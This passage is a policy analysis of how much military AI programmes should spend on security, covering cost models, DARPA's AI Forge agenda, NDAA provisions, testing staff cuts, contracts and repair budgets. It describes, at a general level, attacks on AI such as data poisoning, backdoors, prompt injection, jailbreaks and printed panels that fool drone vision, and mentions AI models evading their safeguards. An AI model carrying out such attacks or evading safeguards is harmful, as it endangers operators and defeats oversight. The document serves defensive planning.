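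Left to themselves, programmes will also spend too little on knowledge that others can use. Suppose a $30 million study of how to detect backdoors would save each of ten drone programmes $5 million. The study is worth doing because it would save them $50 million in total, but no single programme would pay $30 million to save $5 million. Even if all ten agreed to share the cost, each would do better if it could read the results without paying its share. Economists call such knowledge a public good, and the usual remedy is for a central body to pay for it.

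Crovitz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to private companies, which get only part of the benefit when their research makes everyone's AI more reliable. Even with a central fund, each programme has to pay to fit the defences to its own system and test them there.

### Should security get a fixed share?

Programme managers rarely know v or α, and a manager who wants to spend nothing on security can choose values that justify it. In the example, if α were 0.005 instead of 0.1, the best extra spending would be zero. A fixed share avoids that argument, because legislators can state it in a sentence and check it every year.

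Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made the best-known proposal in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in *Science* in May 2024). They called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Eligible work includes making systems robust, understanding models' inner workings, testing for dangerous abilities, reducing bias, and defending against people who misuse AI. Only some of this work is AI security in the military sense.

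Bengio and colleagues supported the call with an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. The estimate is evidence of neglect, though publications are a rough guide to spending. It doesn't show that the right share is a third rather than a tenth. A third of the $2.2 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI research and development in 2027 would be about $730 million, more than 30 times the combined cost of the three security research projects with a public price. Nobody has shown that the last few hundred million dollars would do as much good as the first few hundred million.

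Other proposals are much lower. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) suggested that US agencies could move 5 to 10 per cent of their existing AI research funds to security and assurance. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. These figures apply to different budgets and different kinds of work, and none was calculated from marginal returns.

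A single share also fits some programmes much better than others. In the Gordon–Loeb example, doubling the loss at stake to $1 billion raises the best security spending by about half, from $35 million to $53 million. If the loss at stake is $25 million or less, the best extra spending is zero. A programme to predict when truck tyres will wear out might be in that group, but a fixed share would make it spend the same percentage of its budget on security as a programme to develop a targeting system.

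Theory gives some support to a constant share when nobody knows how well safety research will work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Among the rules Gan tested, committing to constant shares in advance did almost as well as choosing the shares after learning how productive safety research was. This did not hold when safety research also advanced capability, because the same shares then had different effects on the pace of development.

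Gan's model also compares ways of freeing computing for safety. It starts with 50 per cent of computing for capability research, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for customers. In the main scenario, moving computing from customers to safety, with more of the safety work done early, cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. The best rule that also took computing from capability research lowered the probability by less than one further percentage point. The armed forces' nearest equivalent to customers is units already using AI, so a ministry could free resources for security by limiting those units' use of AI instead of cutting capability research.

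These probabilities follow from assumptions about the danger of losing control of very advanced AI, not from evidence about enemy attacks on weapons. The source of funds also matters more under other assumptions, and Gan finds cases in which the money should come from capability research. The argument for acting early applies more easily to military AI, since knowledge gained at the start of a programme can protect everything built afterwards.

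### What a share measures, and how to game it

The share of a budget labelled as security doesn't measure how hard the resulting system is to attack. A programme with a $100 million budget might spend $5 million on security. If its managers relabel $29 million of data cleaning, software testing and routine network maintenance as security, the share rises to 34 per cent and meets the target set by Bengio and colleagues, even though the work hasn't changed.

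Managers can also raise the security share by shrinking the total AI budget. Another programme that spends $10 million of its $100 million AI budget on security, or 10 per cent, could raise that share to 25 per cent by moving $60 million of software work into the aircraft budget. Auditors would have to check both the security work and everything that managers had left out of the AI budget.

Some ambiguous labels are honest. Gan notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, and that genuine safety research can advance capability. For example, DARPA's *AI Forge* agenda of June 2026 lists this problem under interpretability (the study of why AI systems behave as they do): how to evaluate AI that makes scientific discoveries in fields such as chemistry and materials science. That research could expose false results, but it could also help engineers build better scientific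 AI.

Comparisons between organisations have the same weakness. Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) reports that philanthropies spend roughly $1 on AI safety and security research for every $400 spent on advancing AI. The $1 excludes company and government spending on safety and security, so 1 to 400 is not the overall ratio.

Ministries could instead set targets for results, such as the time and money a red team needs to defeat a system. These targets measure security more directly than a spending share does, but managers can game them by choosing a weak red team or a narrow test. A minimum share is most useful as a temporary rule for programmes that have not yet measured their weaknesses. Once a programme has red-team results, they are a better guide to how much it should spend on security than the average share is.

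### What public money should buy

Public money does the most good where companies have little reason to spend their own. Kraprayoon expects companies to fix problems that lose them customers or expose them to lawsuits, such as bad service from a chatbot or crashes by a self-driving car. They have less reason to study why models develop unexpected abilities, since that research is expensive and brings in little immediate income. Protecting AI infrastructure against a foreign state may take years, and companies may each wait for another to start. When many AI agents from different firms interact and cause damage, it may be unclear who is liable, so no firm has a strong reason to prevent it.

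DARPA makes a similar case in *AI Forge*, a joint programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It argues that some military needs, such as meeting strict certification standards and working safely with old equipment, offer companies no quick return, so these problems are "underfunded and under-explored". Eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies helped choose the problems at a workshop in January 2026. DARPA plans to revise the list every six months.

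The agenda gives no spending figures to support this claim, and an agency that funds research has an interest in saying that its subject needs money. The claim is also more convincing for some problems than for others. A company that sells AI agents to businesses loses customers if hidden instructions can make the agents leak files, so it will pay for at least some defences. It has much less reason to study printed panels on tanks, or agents that work across several classification levels.

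*Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, part of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's 2021 final report to the US government, described protection of AI systems as "an afterthought", with too little investment in research. It cited a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The survey was small and predates the spread of language models, so it is weak evidence about spending today.

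Adversarial robustness is the part of the agenda closest to AI security. It covers five problems, one of which is poisoned training data. DARPA considers it probably impossible to guarantee that data collected from the whole internet are clean, so it wants researchers to limit how much any suspect batch can influence a model. It also wants tests that reveal a backdoor's effects even when nobody can find the poisoned files. Such tests are a good candidate for central funding because many programmes could use them.

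An enemy may also adapt, perhaps by using AI to make thousands of probing attacks a second. DARPA wants defences that recognise probing and respond by raising the attacker's costs. In Ebel and Mitra's model, this increases c, which could make deterrence affordable where it otherwise isn't. The defences must not slow honest users so much that they stop using the system.

The agenda also covers groups of agents in which an enemy controls one member, and systems that keep learning while in use. For the latter, DARPA wants methods that remove the effect of malicious data without retraining the whole model. The last of the five problems is measurement, which requires shared tests against attackers who adapt, with results reliable enough for officials who decide whether a system may enter service.

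Shared tests deserve priority because without them a ministry can't tell whether the other research has worked. The Paris Peace Forum, which consulted researchers and funders in ten countries, found that research teams' results are hard to compare because the teams use different tests and have different access to models and computing power. A team with little computing power will tend to underestimate what an AI system can do. The Forum concludes that the way funders distribute money is a bigger obstacle than the total amount. Its consultation was about AI used for cyberattacks, but military researchers who lack access to a model or a test range face much the same difficulty.

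Interpretability research would help less directly. Most current methods show which features of an input correlate with a decision. DARPA wants methods that identify what inside the model caused the decision and predict how the model will behave under stress. With such a method, engineers might discover that a white square on a tank makes the model answer "car", even if none of their test photographs showed such a square. DARPA also wants ways to trace a failure back through many steps without access to the model's internals, which would suit buyers of closed commercial models. However, a fluent but false automatic explanation could make operators trust a faulty system. This research may take years to improve any particular drone, so a single programme has little reason to fund it.

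The agenda's third area, control, covers ways to keep AI systems within limits people set and to correct them when they go wrong.

Two American policy groups have proposed ways to fund this kind of work. In the America First Policy Institute's brief, Crovitz and colleagues recommend spending about $50 million a year, through DARPA and the NSF, on the same three areas as *AI Forge*. They also propose prizes for breakthroughs and a permanent Pentagon programme, with its own funding, to develop protection for AI agents. The $50 million would be roughly twice the publicly known cost of the Pentagon's three dedicated security projects in 2026, but about 2 per cent of the Pentagon's 2027 request for AI research and development. The sum is small enough that there would probably be enough good projects to fund.

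In an FAS memo, Kraprayoon puts more weight on people and access. He proposes a consortium led by DARPA and the NSF. Companies would supply models and computing power in return for early use of the results and help from publicly funded researchers. *AI Forge*, announced later, has a similar structure. The memo also proposes a fellowship for young researchers and for managers of small, fast grants. This would cost about $40 million a year, including the grants, or $5 million to $10 million for a trial. Kraprayoon accepts that agencies could start on a smaller scale with money they already have.

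The two groups' methods suit different problems. Grants are better for interpretability, where nobody can specify the answer in advance. A prize could work for a defence against hidden instructions, because judges can test each entry by attacking it. The judges would need to give attackers time to adapt to each defence before paying the winner.

### A ranked budget for one programme

A hypothetical programme has $300 million to develop a small reconnaissance drone, and its contractor has adapted a vision model that anyone can download. As in the first example, attacks would cause an expected loss of $200 million if the programme spent nothing on security. Of this, $80 million comes from break-ins to the computers that hold the model, $50 million from poisoned data or backdoors, $40 million from printed panels and decoys, and $30 million from models stolen from downed drones. Different enemy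 units use different routes of attack, so the losses can be added together.

Another assumption is that the last dollar of capability work is worth $1.50. The costs below include the value of any accuracy or time lost to a measure, and each row is calculated with the measures above it already in place. All the figures are invented, but the order of the measures reflects the evidence on which attacks are most practical in the field.

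| Rank | Measure | Cost, $ million | Loss avoided, $ million | Loss avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access control, signed models and fast updates | 8 | 56 | $7.00 |
| 2 | Supplier records and inspection of training data | 6 | 24 | $4.00 |
| 3 | Red-team attacks on the prototype, with repairs | 9 | 27 | $3.00 |
| 4 | Retraining on photographs of printed panels and decoys | 7 | 14 | $2.00 |
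| 5 | One-tenth of a joint study of backdoors | 3 | 5 | $1.67 |
| 6 | Tamper-resistant storage for the model | 10 | 12 | $1.20 |
| 7 | Adversarial training against changes to every pixel | 5 | 2 | $0.40 |

The programme should fund the first five measures, because each avoids more than $1.50 of loss per dollar spent. They cost $33 million, or 11 per cent of the budget, and reduce the expected loss from $200 million to $74 million. If the last dollar of capability work were worth only $1.10, tamper-resistant storage would also qualify, and security's share of the budget would rise to 14 per cent.

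The ministry should collect the $3 million for the joint study from each programme or pay for the study centrally, since each manager would be tempted to let the other nine pay. The ranking also differs from the order of the work. The contractor needs to start keeping supplier records before it chooses its data and components, while the red team has to wait for a prototype.

The ranking would change if the enemy responded to the new defences. After the first five measures, theft from downed drones is the largest remaining risk, at $30 million. Enemy units that could no longer break into the network might collect wrecks instead. If that doubled the loss to $60 million, tamper-resistant storage would avoid $24 million of it for the same $10 million cost. It would then rank fourth, ahead of retraining on printed panels, and the programme should buy it. The programme should keep some of its security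 money uncommitted until the red team has tried the prototype.

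## What would putting security first require?

A drone programme that sets aside $33 million for security still needs specialists to attack its prototype, a contract that lets them attack the supplier's model, and engineers to fix the flaws they find. It also needs an official who can hold the drone back until the fixes work. The United States has written rules for much of this, most of them since December 2025, but few came with funding. Some of their deadlines have passed with no public evidence that the Pentagon met them, and others fall in 2027 and 2028. In 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its independent testing office by about half.

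The rules differ in legal force. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. NSPM-11, the June 2026 White House directive, binds government agencies, but a later president can withdraw it and nobody can sue to enforce it. The authorization act for 2027 was still a bill on 8 December 2026.

### What the 2026 act requires

Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days to write and carry out a policy on the cybersecurity of all its AI systems. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, lists the threats the policy must address, including prompt injection, model extraction, tampering, data leaks and attacks through suppliers. The policy must also cover jailbreaks, in which a user writes prompts that bypass a model's restrictions, and serialization attacks, in which harmful code hidden in a model's file runs when an engineer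 opens the file. A separate report to Congress had to identify gaps in the department's protection and any extra money or legal powers the department needed.

Section 1513 extends security requirements to contractors. The Pentagon must develop a framework that covers disloyal staff, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering and theft, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). It must then change its purchasing rules so that any company developing, storing or hosting AI for it has to follow the framework. The requirements get stricter as the risk rises, and the strictest should protect a company's models about as well as the government protects its own military and intelligence computers. The act also directs the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to Lawfare.

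Neither section names evasion attacks, such as a printed panel that makes a drone mistake a tank for a car. The Pentagon may cover them anyway, because both lists are open-ended. But an official could deal with every named threat without checking whether paint or tyres fool a camera. The emphasis on files, networks and suppliers fits the evidence that ordinary break-ins are often more practical than mathematical attacks. It suits target recognition less well, because an attacker can fool those systems by changing what is in front of the camera.

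When the Pentagon sets requirements for contractors, it must weigh the "costs of slowing" AI development against the benefits of security. Congress let the department decide how to do this. In *The NDAA*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) expect the Pentagon to favour speed, as its January 2026 AI strategy did. The act sets a deadline for a progress update but not for the framework itself. The framework must include a timetable, measures of progress, and an account of the resources it needs and how to fund them. That could give Congress its first official estimate of what it would cost to secure the AI that contractors supply.

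The most ambitious requirement is a common way of assessing AI models. Under section 1533, the Pentagon must form a team from its technology, research and purchasing offices, develop a standard assessment, and use it on every major AI system by 1 January 2028. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) lists the assessment's contents, including performance standards, test procedures, records of each model's development, and security requirements.

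Congress let the team set the standards, so a poorly protected system could pass if those standards are low. The section also specifies no consequence for a system that fails. The assessment is compulsory only for major systems, defined as those already in operational use with at least 500 users a year. It therefore comes after fielding, and it would not cover a drone model with 300 operators. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating models that the Pentagon is considering adopting. These guidelines have no minimum number of users, so evaluations that follow them could catch some weaknesses earlier.

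Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare for AI more advanced than any that now exists. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee's strategy must cover technical limits on such AI, ways for people to override it, and the money and staff the department will need. The Pentagon's chief financial officer is a member, so the committee could be where the department decides how to divide money between capability and security. But it has no staff or budget of its own, and Basumallik and colleagues think its busy members may hand the work to junior officials, who would be more likely to put off difficult decisions.

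According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the act also bans the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea more generally. The defence secretary can allow exceptions for research, testing and some security operations. A ban costs little compared with a research programme, but buyers need good supplier records to enforce it.

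### Which deadlines has the Pentagon met?

Outsiders can check very few of the deadlines, because most of the reports go to congressional committees or to officials in the White House.

| Requirement | Deadline | Who should hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| Creation of the Steering Committee (section 1535) | 1 April 2026 | Nobody outside the Pentagon |
| Creation of the model assessment team (section 1533) | 1 June 2026 | Defence committees, within 30 days |
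| Department-wide AI security policy (section 1512) | 16 June 2026 | Nobody outside the Pentagon |
| Progress update on the contractor framework (section 1513) | 16 June 2026 | Defence committees |
| Report on gaps in AI security (section 1512) | 31 August 2026 | Armed services committees |
| Plan for computing facilities and a test range (NSPM-11) | 3 September 2026 | No publication required |
| Baseline security practices and test methods (NSPM-11) | 3 October 2026 | White House officials, before any publication |
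| Steering Committee's report | 31 January 2027 | Congress, and the public for the unclassified part |
| Standard assessment for AI models (section 1533) | 1 June 2027 | Defence committees, within 30 days |
| Assessment of all major AI systems (section 1533) | 1 January 2028 | Defence committees, within 30 days |
| Contractor security framework (section 1513) | None | Not specified |

There appears to be no public confirmation that the Pentagon met any of the 2026 deadlines. This is only weak evidence of failure, since it could have met them all without announcing it. Basumallik and colleagues had found no sign of the Steering Committee by 30 June, three months after its deadline, but they add that the act does not require the Pentagon to report the committee's creation. Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defence secretary on 3 March about the committee's importance for competition with China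 and requested a briefing within 60 days (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy*, 2026).

The office responsible for the assessment team has meanwhile become less open. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office. The order did not change the office's legal duties. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's new website names only two officials. An anonymous source told Vincent that the director of the Maven programme had left and that several other senior jobs were vacant. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven.

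If the source is right, the office has to design an assessment for the whole department while short of senior staff. A unit that finds a weakness in Maven would also have a hard time knowing who has the authority to act on it.

### What NSPM-11 adds

The White House told agencies to prioritise research that makes AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It did not say how much to spend or which other research should receive less funding. A project to help a drone recognise snow-covered tanks would count as robustness research even if nobody on it studied deliberate attacks.

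Other instructions in the memorandum are more concrete. Within 120 days, the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency had to draw up baseline AI security practices for military and intelligence agencies. They also had to submit standard methods for testing AI systems, including methods for keeping high-security systems sound once they are in service. A common baseline matters more because the memorandum also orders agencies to start exchanging data and models, and a backdoor in a shared model could reach every agency that takes a copy.

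The AI test range is further off. The White House memorandum asked for a plan for advanced computing facilities, which should include setting up a range for national security uses. It set a deadline for the plan but not for the range, which is "subject to the availability of appropriations". A closing clause applies the same condition to the whole memorandum, including the research priority. The Senate Appropriations Committee's defence bill for 2027 was still a draft six weeks into the fiscal year.

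A shared test range could save programmes much duplicated work. To test whether a printed panel fools a drone at 100 feet, testers need vehicles, cameras, airspace and people who can make the panels. A small programme that must arrange all of this for a single test may use a simulation instead, but some attacks that worked in simulation have failed outdoors.

The memorandum also required agencies, within the same 120 days, to revise their purchasing procedures so that the newest commercial models reach military and intelligence staff quickly. Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear how this fits with the work of the assessment team, which has until June 2027. Agencies could spend months buying models under the faster procedures before the Pentagon has a standard security test for them.

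### What the 2027 act would change

By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the next authorization act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). A negotiated text followed on 8 December. A proposal from either chamber becomes law only if it is in the text that both chambers pass and the president signs.

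In May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed a central programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The draft is in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Suppose a soldier notices that a drone classifies every tank marked with a white square as a car. The soldier could report the fault without risking punishment, and an official would decide whether it needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. If the response was department-wide, units would have to stop using the drone until somebody confirmed that engineers had made any repairs listed in a corrective plan.

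An official under pressure to keep the drones flying could avoid this stoppage by choosing a programme-level response. The House Armed Services Committee draft also requires proof only that engineers have made the repairs, and lets the official decide whether to order a new test to see if they work. Even so, the programme would give the Pentagon a record it lacks of how its AI systems fail in service. The draft would require unclassified annual reports to Congress with the number of incidents and the main trends. After a few years, planners could use those reports to replace some of the guesses in a security budget.

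The same draft includes a "rapid deployment framework" intended to put new AI models on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The process includes security reviews, adversarial testing and supplier checks. Thirty days may be enough to run a standard set of known attacks on a language model, but it gives specialists very little time to invent new ones. Each of DARPA's SABER exercises is due to last nine months. The draft would have officials measure how long each approval takes, but not how many weaknesses the reviews find or miss. The 30-day goal would not apply to a model built for a single weapon, such as a reconnaissance drone.

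The Senate committee's bill deals more directly with attacks on AI. According to PRIA's summary of the bill, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the Pentagon would have to name a senior official for adversarial AI by 1 March 2027 and set up a permanent structure for managing the problem by 15 January 2028. A named official could defend a security budget that currently has no obvious owner, but one who could neither control money nor stop a programme would mostly produce advice.

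The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes several smaller measures in its research title. One is a trial of software that automatically checks how well the data in AI systems are protected. Another continues work on hardening weapons against cyberattack, and the House draft of that measure would add at least three weapons to an existing trial of near real-time monitoring.

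Congress could require the Pentagon's research chief to certify whether each service's proposed spending on AI security is adequate. The House draft would have required this for basic research, applied research and advanced technology, and the defence secretary would have had to tell Congress which budgets had failed. Negotiators may have weakened the provision, as the section's heading now says "guidance" instead of "certification". If Congress applied the House version to AI security, a service that asked for too little would have to explain itself in public or raise its request.

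### Who does the testing

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the people who develop them. The armed services run most of the tests, and the office approves the test plans, analyses the results and reports to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46 and to end its contractor support.

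In his memo, Hegseth cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work in the office, and argued that such work slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that such a small staff might not be able to oversee critical programmes properly.

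The cuts did not cancel the services' own tests, and a smaller office might still catch the worst problems if it chose its programmes well. But AI adds to the office's work. A model may need new tests each time engineers retrain it, whereas a tank that passes its tests will perform in much the same way next year. Somebody also has to read the test plan and ask whether anyone will try to deceive the system, which managers in a hurry have little reason to do. The cuts are expected to save about 13 times the combined cost of the three AI security research projects with a public price, although they affect the testing of every kind of weapon.

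Seven months later, Congress put a limit on further cuts. According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 1507 of the 2026 act bars the defence secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational testing without first sending Congress a formal certification. The section does not guarantee the teams' size or require them to know anything about machine learning, so a team could lose most of its staff without violating the section.

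The negotiated 2027 text has a section on the testing office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. The Senate committee's bill would make the commander of a proposed robotics command the main authority for operational tests of robotic and autonomous systems, according to PRIA. This could concentrate rare expertise, but a commander who wants the systems in service would judge them less independently than an outside office would.

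The law may require about 50 red-team specialists, more than the whole staff of the testing office after the cuts. This rough estimate assumes that the Pentagon has 70 major AI systems and that a red team of five people needs a month to examine each. One team could examine seven systems between 1 June 2027, when the standard assessment is due, and 1 January 2028, so the Pentagon would need ten teams. The number of major systems is not public, and a lighter assessment would need fewer people but would also find less.

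The White House has told agencies to use special pay and hiring powers to recruit AI experts, and to create a reserve of outside specialists. Congress has ordered AI security training for the Pentagon's workforce. Such training can teach an analyst to recognise a suspicious document, but it is unlikely to produce someone who can design a new attack. The reserve might supply people with that skill sooner, provided they can get security clearances and their employers do not sell the systems being tested.

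### What contracts need to allow

Testers who attack a commercial model through an ordinary subscription may break the supplier's terms of use and lose their accounts. A contract can give a military red team permission to attack the model, enough queries to test it thoroughly, and access to the exact version soldiers will use, since retraining can change a model's weaknesses.

A red team also needs the model's parameters to attack as effectively as an enemy who has stolen the model, so a buyer who tests only through a subscription may underestimate the danger. Suppliers have good reason to refuse to share them, because the parameters are among their most valuable property and thieves could also steal them from the Pentagon. One compromise is to let testers with security clearances work on the supplier's premises, on computers that the parameters never leave.

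NSPM-11 meets some of these requirements. It bars suppliers from making secret changes, and agencies can write that rule into contracts, which would let them test each important new version before soldiers receive it. The White House also wants joint red-team exercises, but only with willing companies. In its client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements. Section 1513 of the 2026 act would make companies protect their parameters and training data, but it gives the Pentagon no explicit right to examine them.

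In October 2026, senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would set reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more. The bill, described in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), is not law. Companies would have to disclose their security practices, who can access their models' parameters, and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards. They would also have to confirm every 90 days that this information was still accurate, and report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovery.

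For other vulnerabilities, a company would have seven days from when it discovers the problem is material, which leaves it some room to decide when the seven days begin. The bill would help the Pentagon learn what companies know about their own models, but a red team would still have to look for problems the companies have missed.

The Senate committee's authorization bill would require contractors that use AI to submit a machine-readable list of its components before they win a contract, and to report changes within 48 hours. The Pentagon could then search these supplier records for a compromised model. The work would be hardest for small firms. According to PRIA, the bill also offers small businesses up to $100,000 each towards a general cybersecurity assessment, with a total limit of $50 million, enough to give 500 firms the maximum grant.

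The Pentagon's bargaining position depends on having other suppliers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks. With eight suppliers, it can do without one that refuses testing. But the department has already fallen out with Anthropic over the company's restrictions on military uses of its models, so a dispute over terms can leave the armed forces without access to a leading model. Testing rights are easier to secure before the Pentagon signs a contract and units come to rely on the product.

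### Money for repairs

A red team makes a system safer only if somebody fixes the flaws it finds. In 2026, AI tools made it much easier to find flaws in ordinary software, and repairs did not always keep up. Anthropic gave selected organisations a powerful model for securing their software and published a ledger of flaws found by AI. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to "Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes" (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026). About 4 per cent of these flaws had a recorded fix. The true share may be higher, since some reports were probably recent and some maintainers may have made repairs that the ledger does not show.

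Large companies can fix many security flaws quickly. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year ("Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws," Krebs on Security, October 2026). But military AI often combines products from large companies with code from small contractors and volunteers, who have far fewer engineers to spare.

More money for red teams can increase the backlog of unfixed flaws. Suppose a team finds 30 flaws a month and the contractor's engineers can fix 20. After a year, 120 known flaws remain. If the ministry doubles the red team so that it finds 60 a month, but adds no engineers, 480 remain. Commanders can use the longer list to decide which systems to isolate or stop using, but it would also be valuable to an enemy who stole it.

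A weakness in a model usually takes longer to repair than a mistake in code. In the example of the $300 million drone programme, $9 million covered both red-team attacks and repairs. If the attacks cost $3 million and reveal 12 weaknesses that each cost $500,000 to fix and retest, the repairs use the other $6 million. A manager who had budgeted only for the attacks would have to find that $6 million elsewhere or field the drone with known weaknesses.

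Budget rules are another obstacle because test attacks on a prototype and repairs to a system in service often draw on different accounts. The House Armed Services Committee draft would let the Pentagon use research, procurement or operating money at any stage of a software product's life, so a programme could pay for an urgent repair from whichever of these accounts had funds. This would also make it easier to spend security money on new features, so Congress would need to set aside a minimum for repairs or at least see a separate figure for them. According to PRIA, the Senate committee's bill would require a strategy within 180 days for using AI to find and fix flaws, but a strategy alone would not fund the engineers needed for this work.

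A programme with too few engineers to repair every flaw can start with the ones attackers already use. Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded software flaws, so this would shorten the urgent list considerably. The method is less reliable for weapons, because a foreign state may hold back an effective attack until a war begins.

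## What is the case for slowing capability work?

Most arguments for slowing military AI support delaying the fielding of particular systems until testers have attacked them. Late repairs can be expensive, one flaw can disable every system that shares a model, units find it hard to give up tools they have trained with, and a manipulated system could mislead commanders in a crisis. Only the argument that rivals steal or copy what unsecured laboratories produce supports slowing research itself, and it applies to few projects.

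### The cost of late repairs

Every complex system contains weaknesses. If a weakness costs much more to remove once the design is settled, a programme that puts off security will either pay more in total or leave the weakness in place. This is a reason to keep a system at the design stage until its security requirements are settled, and then to keep it out of service until engineers have fixed the weaknesses they find.

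The best-known evidence is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. It draws on reports about selected weapons that Pentagon testers attacked between 2012 and 2017, and on interviews with staff from nine large programmes. Nearly all the major weapons tested in that period had flaws that an enemy could use to stop a mission. Two testers got into one weapon in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. When a third team rebooted a system, its operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed.

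These were ordinary software flaws, and the audit did not look at attacks on AI models. The weapons were still in development, so some programmes may have fixed the flaws before fielding. But most tests lasted only days or weeks, so the testers probably missed other flaws.

The audit also explains why repairs are slow. One programme was supposed to install software patches within 21 days of their release, but fully testing a patch could take months because a change to one component can affect others. Some deployed weapons can receive updates only when they return to particular locations. In one system, only 1 of 20 flaws found in an earlier test had been fixed, which programme officials blamed on the contractor. The next test team used the same flaws to take control of the system.

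GAO states that adding security late is harder and more expensive than designing it in, but gives no figures. Its 2021 follow-up, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, shows how some of the extra cost arises. Three of the five weapon contracts it examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon signed them. The Pentagon later added security requirements to three contracts, two of them only in general terms. When the government changes a contract after signing it, the contractor can ask for more time and money.

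*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) tested the common belief that problems are harder to fix later, using data from 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. A typical coding error took 10 minutes to fix during code review and 13 during system testing. A mistake in the requirements took 13 minutes in the first review and 24 in system testing, but times varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Only planning mistakes showed a significant increase, from 8 minutes to 24. Engineers at IBM and Toshiba had earlier reported that fixing a flaw after delivery in a large project cost 117 and 137 times as much, respectively, as fixing it early, but their raw data are not available.

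How much money early fixes save depends heavily on which ratio applies. In the earlier example of a $300 million drone programme, engineers fixed 12 weaknesses in the prototype for $6 million. If late fixes cost 1.3 times as much, as for the coding errors, fixing the same weaknesses later would cost about $8 million. At IBM's ratio, it would cost $702 million, more than twice the cost of the whole programme.

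Neither ratio applies well to weapons. The median project in the 2016 study lasted 61 days, every team used the same disciplined method, and the data end before delivery, which is when retrofits begin. Menzies and colleagues make no claim about defence software. They accept that early mistakes in the basic design of something like an aircraft carrier may still be too expensive to correct, although the software for its radar displays can be changed cheaply.

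The same distinction applies to AI. Engineers can retrain a recognition model and send it to every drone. In a 2022 study, RAND expected this to take days to weeks once the engineers know about the attack. But if the drone's chip is too small to run a hardened model, somebody has to replace the chip. If the contractor kept no record of where the training photographs came from, nobody may be able to reconstruct one. The difficulty of late repairs is therefore a strong argument for slowing capability work when the problem lies in hardware, data records or contracts, but a weak one when a software update can fix it.

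### Security tests under the present schedule

Many of the Pentagon's fastest programmes leave cybersecurity checks until late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reviewed 19 programmes on a fast-track route meant to produce a prototype or a fielded system within five years. Only four had completed, or planned to complete, the recommended cybersecurity assessments before moving to the next stage, compared with three of 12 the year before. The slower project to fit new engines to the B-52 bomber also plans to run two of its main cybersecurity tests after production starts.

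GAO (2026) found that the cuts to the Pentagon's independent testing office "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", and reported fears among the office's staff that the armed services could use the fast-track route to avoid some tests. GAO also found that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

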